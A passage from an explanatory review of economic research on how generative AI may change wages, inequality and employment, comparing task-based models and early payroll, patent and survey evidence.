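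The available evidence favours the lower value. Althoff and Reichardt's 1.57 is the midpoint of two published estimates. Hosseini and Lichtinger call 5 standard but cite no estimate for occupations, and they note that estimates for skilled and unskilled labour are usually between 1.4 and 2. A somewhat higher value may still be reasonable in their main model, which has about 900 detailed occupations, because closely related occupations should be easier to substitute for one another.

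An elasticity of 5 is harder to defend in the dynamic version of their model, which has only 94 broad occupations. That version leaves out productivity gains, so AI only shortens the time people need to retrain. The variance of log wages between occupations falls by about 9%, with half of the fall occurring within five years. In the long run, employment of lawyers, judges and others in legal professions rises by 136%, while their pay falls by only 17%. At an elasticity of 1.57, pay would have to fall by about 42% to create that many jobs, and a cut that large would deter many of the people who enter these professions in the model.

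The elasticity between tasks within a job seems to matter less for simplification. Althoff and Reichardt set it at 0.49, following Humlum's 2021 study of robot adoption, and report no results for other values. Suppose a job has two equally important tasks, and a worker is fully qualified for one but three levels short in a skill the other requires. If AI lowers that requirement by one level, the worker's output rises by 13% with fixed proportions, 12% at an elasticity of one and 10% at an elasticity of 2. The elasticity would matter more if machines did automated tasks very cheaply, but Althoff and Reichardt assume a cost saving of only 27%, as Acemoglu did in 2024.

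### Four models compared

The next table adds Freund and Mann's projection for generative AI and Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of automation between 1980 and 2016.

| Model | Are tasks bundled? | Elasticity within a job | How skills are inferred | Do tasks become easier? | Do workers move and learn? | Wage inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | No | Not applicable | From each group's past jobs and wages | No | They move between tasks but don't learn | Rises between demographic groups |
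| Freund and Mann | Yes | 1 | From pay and choice of occupation | No | They move but don't learn | Low earners gain slightly more, overall effect unclear |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Yes | 0 | From the training that workers' occupations require | Yes | They move, and retrain in the dynamic version | Rises between occupations |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Yes | 0.49 | From test scores and work histories | Yes | They move and learn | Falls |

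Some of the disagreement arises because studies examine different technologies. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied machines and software that took over routine tasks, so their finding that automation increased inequality does not contradict a forecast that generative AI will reduce it. Researchers also cannot simply apply their method to AI because, as Althoff and Reichardt point out, it uses the effects a technology has already had to estimate how losses spread between groups.

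The models of generative AI also differ in which effects of the technology they include. Freund and Mann include automation but not simplification. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model, automation changes who can enter an occupation, but firms never replace workers with machines. When they add such replacement, its effect on inequality ranges from a large increase to a decrease, depending on assumptions for which they have little evidence.

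Models also disagree because researchers link tasks to wages in different ways. Freund and Mann find that automation causes large gains and losses among people in the same occupation, while Althoff and Reichardt find that it hardly affects relative wages. Their results probably differ because they infer skills differently. Freund and Mann infer 38 task-specific skills, so losing a task can greatly change a worker's pay. Althoff and Reichardt use five skills, which raise productivity by the same percentage in every task except those whose requirements the worker doesn't meet. Removing a task then changes relative pay only if its requirements are unusual for the job. Freund and Mann may exaggerate how specialised workers are, but five scores, most of them from tests taken in youth, probably miss much real specialisation.

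Running the same task ratings through several models would separate differences due to technology from differences due to method. This can be done with the two models that include easier tasks, because both pairs of researchers have published their ratings.

### Inequality between and within occupations

Hosseini and Lichtinger's model gives everyone in an occupation the same wage, so it covers only inequality between occupations. In their combined scenario, the variance of log wages between occupations rises by about 15%. In the survey data that Freund and Mann use, about 30% of the variance in log wages is between occupations. If that share applied here and inequality within occupations did not change, the total variance would rise by only about 4%. A fall of about 6% in the variance within occupations would cancel the increase.

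Althoff and Reichardt's model includes wage inequality both within and between occupations, so the 24% fall it predicts in the 90/10 ratio is not directly comparable with Hosseini and Lichtinger's 9% rise. Both forecasts could be right if AI narrowed wage gaps within occupations but widened them between occupations. But Althoff and Reichardt predict that simplification also narrows the gaps between occupations, and they do not report how much of the total fall comes from each source.

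### Capital income and unemployment

Wage inequality can fall without income inequality falling, because people also receive income from the companies and machines they own. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, if machines take over 22% of the work in an occupation, about 20% of the occupation's revenue pays for the machines. The model does not track who receives that money.

Wage inequality can fall while income inequality rises. Suppose one person earns $40,000 in wages and has no investments, while another earns $120,000 in wages and $30,000 from investments. AI raises their wages to $52,000 and $124,000, and triples the investment income to $90,000. The ratio of their wages falls from 3 to 2.4, but the ratio of their incomes rises from 3.8 to 4.1. Althoff and Reichardt acknowledge that owners of capital may gain more than workers. They also suggest that cheap AI tools could help small businesses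 compete with large ones, while the high fixed costs of producing AI could concentrate income in a few firms.

Their model has no unemployment either, so telemarketers who lose their jobs always find work in another occupation. In reality, some might be out of work for months or leave the labour force, and measures of wage inequality would not include them.

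## What can employment and earnings records tell us so far?

The models of AI make different predictions about who gains within an occupation and between occupations. Records of what happened to workers could in principle show which assumptions are right, but researchers have less than four years of data on individual earnings for generative AI, compared with about 35 years for earlier technologies.

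### Patents and the earnings of American workers

In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues use patents to measure when new technology reached each occupation. They start with "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. They use GPT-4 to sort the tasks in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles into routine and nonroutine, then compare the wording of each patent with each occupation's routine tasks and, separately, its nonroutine tasks. They treat a technology as labour-saving for an occupation if it resembles the occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it resembles the nonroutine ones. The same patent can be both, as with a process for copying DNA that counts as labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

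An occupation's labour-saving exposure in a given industry and year is

θ × log(1 + sum of similarity scores)

where θ is the share of the occupation's tasks that are routine, and the sum covers breakthrough patents issued that year to firms in the industry. Labour-augmenting exposure uses the nonroutine share and the similarity to nonroutine tasks. Since the scores vary by industry and year, Kogan and colleagues can compare people who do the same job in different industries. They linked the scores to Social Security earnings records, with about 2.8 million yearly observations from 1981 to 2016. These records follow people even when they change occupation.

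The table shows the estimated effects of moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile.

| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages in the occupation and industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Average earnings there, over ten years | −0.7% to −1.7% | No clear change |
| Earnings of existing workers, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
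| Earnings of new entrants, compared with what similar existing workers earned before | No clear difference | +2.4% to +4.1% |

Employment fell with labour-saving exposure and rose with labour-augmenting exposure, which supports the way Kogan and colleagues sorted the technologies. They have no direct data on when firms adopted each technology, so the timing is imprecise. To check whether firms were simply inventing things for occupations already in decline, they predicted patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. The estimates were similar, although the loss for existing workers from labour-augmenting technology was no longer statistically significant in the strictest version.

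### Who loses when a technology complements the job

Labour-saving technologies reduced earnings by similar amounts for young and old, and for high and low earners. More than half of the average loss came from a higher risk of leaving an employer and suffering a large fall in earnings.

The losses from labour-augmenting technologies were much more concentrated. Older workers lost earnings on average, but those aged 25 to 35 did not. Workers paid less than the median for their occupation and industry were hardly affected, while the top 5% lost 4.6%. This is unlikely to be just the tendency of unusually high pay to fall back over time, because the estimates adjust for past earnings and the losses from labour-saving technologies do not follow the same pattern.

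Kogan and colleagues conclude that part of a worker's skill is specific to the technology they learned on. An expert in the old system loses that advantage when a better system arrives, even if the occupation expands. A new technology could also hurt the best-paid workers by simplifying their work so that less skilled people can do it. But entrants would then probably not earn more than similar workers did before, so their higher pay favours the explanation based on technology-specific skill. The evidence on entrants is weaker than the rest, because the sample is small and people choose which occupations to enter.

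Either way, models in which everyone in an occupation earns the same wage cannot reproduce these results. Freund and Mann's model cannot fully capture them either, because it assumes that skills never change.

In slides for an earlier version of the paper, Kogan and colleagues apply their estimates to AI. They project that over five years, automation will lower existing workers' earnings by 2.7%, augmentation will raise them by 5.0%, and the loss of skills will lower them by 6.2%, for a net fall of about 4%. The projection leaves out the effects of higher productivity elsewhere in the industry, which appear to be positive in the historical data. It also assumes that AI makes old skills obsolete as quickly as earlier technologies did, which may not be true of a chatbot that anyone can instruct in plain language.

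### The 19% gap for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers take GPT-4's ratings of O\*NET tasks from Eloundou and colleagues, combine them into occupation scores, and sort occupations into five groups by exposure.

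Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Firms hired fewer young workers, and the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell, so the 19% is not a measure of job losses. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%.

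Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which distinguish between delegating a task to the AI and working on it together. Employment of young workers fell where delegation was common, by about 10% for each standard deviation of delegation, after adjusting for collaborative use and overall use. This fits the idea that automation and augmentation have different effects, but the conversation data don't show what employers did with the time saved.

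The size of the gap depends on which occupations the researchers compare. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. Education could be the cause, for example if demand for graduates fell for other reasons. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their findings as descriptive, not causal.

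If AI did cause the gap, an occupation's average exposure would be a poor guide to who is affected, since a 23-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same occupation have the same score. They may do different tasks, or experience may protect the older worker, but the records do not show which. The adjustment came through employment rather than base pay. Autor and Thompson's model predicts almost the reverse for junior software engineers, with lower starting pay and possibly more jobs. However, the payroll results cover many occupations, and employers may be slow to cut starting salaries.

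### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, rather than relying on exposure scores. They used the task ratings only to help choose 11 highly exposed occupations, each with at least one task that a chatbot alone could speed up. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces completed the late 2024 survey, and the researchers linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

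Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users' earnings and recorded hours had changed no differently from those of similar non-users. The estimates rule out average effects above 2%. The estimated effects were also close to zero for daily users and for those who reported large productivity gains.

Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the fall. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms replaced their own beginners with chatbots. The finding does not rule out effects that spread through the market. If customers used chatbots instead of hiring a marketing agency, for example, agencies would hire fewer beginners whether or not they used AI themselves. Many workers in the comparison group also used chatbots. Where employers took no initiative, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work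 and 7% did so daily, compared with 76% and 18% where employers only encouraged it.

Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to move the average. Ambitious people may both try new tools and change jobs, so chatbots did not necessarily cause these moves.

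### How much displacement could the null results hide?

Most studies that compare more exposed with less exposed occupations find no clear fall in overall employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ask how large a fall these results rule out.

They use an exposure measure from a 2026 Anthropic report by Massenkoff and McCrory, which combines ratings of what AI could do with data on how people use Claude. A task counts as 1 if people mostly delegate it to Claude and as one half if they work on it with Claude. It counts as zero if AI could not feasibly do it or if the use is not work-related. An occupation's score is the average of these values, weighted by the time each task takes.

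Meng and Chen's main test re-estimates a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, using the US government's monthly household survey. It has four steps:

1. American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. For the dates in this comparison, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours.
2. If all the saved time became lower employment, an occupation that did 10% of its work with AI would therefore employ about 3.6% fewer people. The benchmark is 0.36.
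3. Meng and Chen assume that AI hours are proportional to exposure. Their figures then imply that the more exposed occupations did about 12.8 percentage points more of their work with AI than the less exposed ones. Under the benchmark, their relative employment would have fallen by about 4.6%.
4. The estimate is a rise of 1.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.0% to +7.6%. Dividing 5.0 by 12.8 gives an upper bound of 0.39. Since this is above 0.36, the data cannot rule out the benchmark.

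A second comparison gives a bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. Neither result is evidence of displacement, since both central estimates are slightly positive.

The benchmark is the case in which customers buy no more than before. Under the earlier formula for hours, g^(η−1), the confidence interval is compatible with any price elasticity of demand from zero to about 2.6. At zero, all the saved time becomes lower employment, while at 2.6, exposed occupations grow substantially. We therefore cannot yet use these data to determine the elasticity, which is one of the most important assumptions in the models.

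The test also assumes that every occupation responds equally to each hour of AI use. Suppose two occupations both become 25% more productive, but the elasticity of demand is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other. Hours fall by 11% in the first and rise by 12% in the second, so the average hardly changes. An upper bound on the common response would then be misleading about both occupations.

The assumption about AI hours is doubtful too. Across 22 broad occupational groups, AI use rose with exposure only about 23% as steeply as the assumption implies. If that applied to detailed occupations, the bound would be about 1.7 instead of 0.39, and the null result would rule out much less. However, when displaced workers move into less exposed occupations, the measured relative decline is larger than the true loss of jobs.

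Unemployment data are even less informative, because people leave unemployment quickly, by finding work or by giving up the search. Under Meng and Chen's assumptions, fewer than 3% of the workers displaced so far would be unemployed in an average month. Meng and Chen report that Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison could detect a gap in unemployment of roughly one percentage point, but under the same assumptions, a gap that large would require employers to have displaced roughly a third of the exposed group.

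The Danish results on pay rule out more. Meng and Chen cite an estimate that Danish users saved about 3% of their working time, and Humlum and Vestergaard would have detected a rise of that percentage in those users' pay.

### When gains and losses cancel

Suppose machines take over a task in three occupations, and half of the workers in each are 0.5 log points better at that task than at the rest of their job. The other half are 0.5 log points worse. Freund and Mann's formula gives these effects on log pay:

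| Share of working time automated | Effect on workers better at the task | Effect on workers worse at it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |

A regression of average pay on exposure gives an estimate of exactly zero, even though half of the workers in the third occupation lost 18% of their pay. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal these losses.

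Researchers could look at the spread of pay changes instead of the average, but ordinary changes in earnings are so large that the effects in the table would add little to it. In Kogan and colleagues' data, five-year earnings growth has a standard deviation of 0.53. Adding the effects would raise it only to 0.54 in the second occupation and 0.57 in the third. Researchers could more practically split workers by a characteristic that predicts who loses, as Kogan and colleagues did with age and relative pay. Humlum and Vestergaard also split their sample by occupation and how workers used chatbots, among other things, but those splits do not separate workers who were good at the automated tasks from those who were bad at them.

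### Time and tasks that payroll data miss

Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This!*, adds that people sometimes spend unpaid time on tasks they enjoy. In his model, an employer can set a minimum paid time for each task but cannot stop workers from adding more. The employer may therefore automate an enjoyable task partly to keep workers from spending too long on it. Two jobs with the same AI technology, automated tasks and payroll can differ in hours worked and the mix of tasks.

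Suppose a programmer is paid for 40 hours a week and spends another 5 unpaid hours polishing code for pleasure. AI takes over the polishing, and the programmer now works 40 hours and produces as much as before. Output per hour worked has risen by 12.5%, but pay, employment and paid hours are unchanged. The programmer has gained free time and lost a task they liked, but neither change appears in payroll data.

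These data also don't show ordinary changes in tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard find that 4% of workers who never use chatbots still report new work because of chatbots. For example, some teachers have to check whether pupils used AI for their homework.

### Measuring tasks before and after adoption

The most useful missing data are records of how long the same people spend on each task before and after they get a new tool. Take the lawyer who spends 40% of the week on document review, and suppose a tool halves the time each document takes. The constant-elasticity formula gives these results:

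| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Increase in output per hour | Review's share of time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 32% |
| 1 | 32% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 57% |

The increases in output are too similar to distinguish in most employment or productivity data, but the time shares differ by a factor of more than two. Researchers could therefore learn more about the elasticity from the time diaries of a few hundred lawyers than from payroll records for millions of workers, provided that they also measured how much faster the tool made review.

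Linking the diaries to individual pay would test whether automating a task lowers pay for workers who were relatively good at it and raises pay for their colleagues. Kogan and colleagues note that an ideal measure of exposure would require data on each worker's skill in each task and the pay attributable to it, and that no such data exist. Pay from a worker's earlier jobs could partly substitute for these data, as in Freund and Mann's method. The records would also have to follow people who leave the occupation. Diaries from colleagues would show whether the employer had moved tasks from one job to another.

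Simpler statistics would also help. Meng and Chen ask researchers who track employment to report AI hours by occupation, how those hours vary with exposure, and the weights they use in their comparisons. Data on prices and sales would show whether customers bought more, which time diaries and pay records cannot show.

Denmark comes closest to having the necessary records, because Humlum and Vestergaard can link survey answers to each person's pay and job changes. But their first survey took place a year after ChatGPT's launch, too late to record how people divided their time before chatbots. Employers that are only now introducing AI agents could still record how workers divide their time beforehand. If they also gave teams access at randomly chosen times, researchers could separate the effects of the agents from other changes at work.
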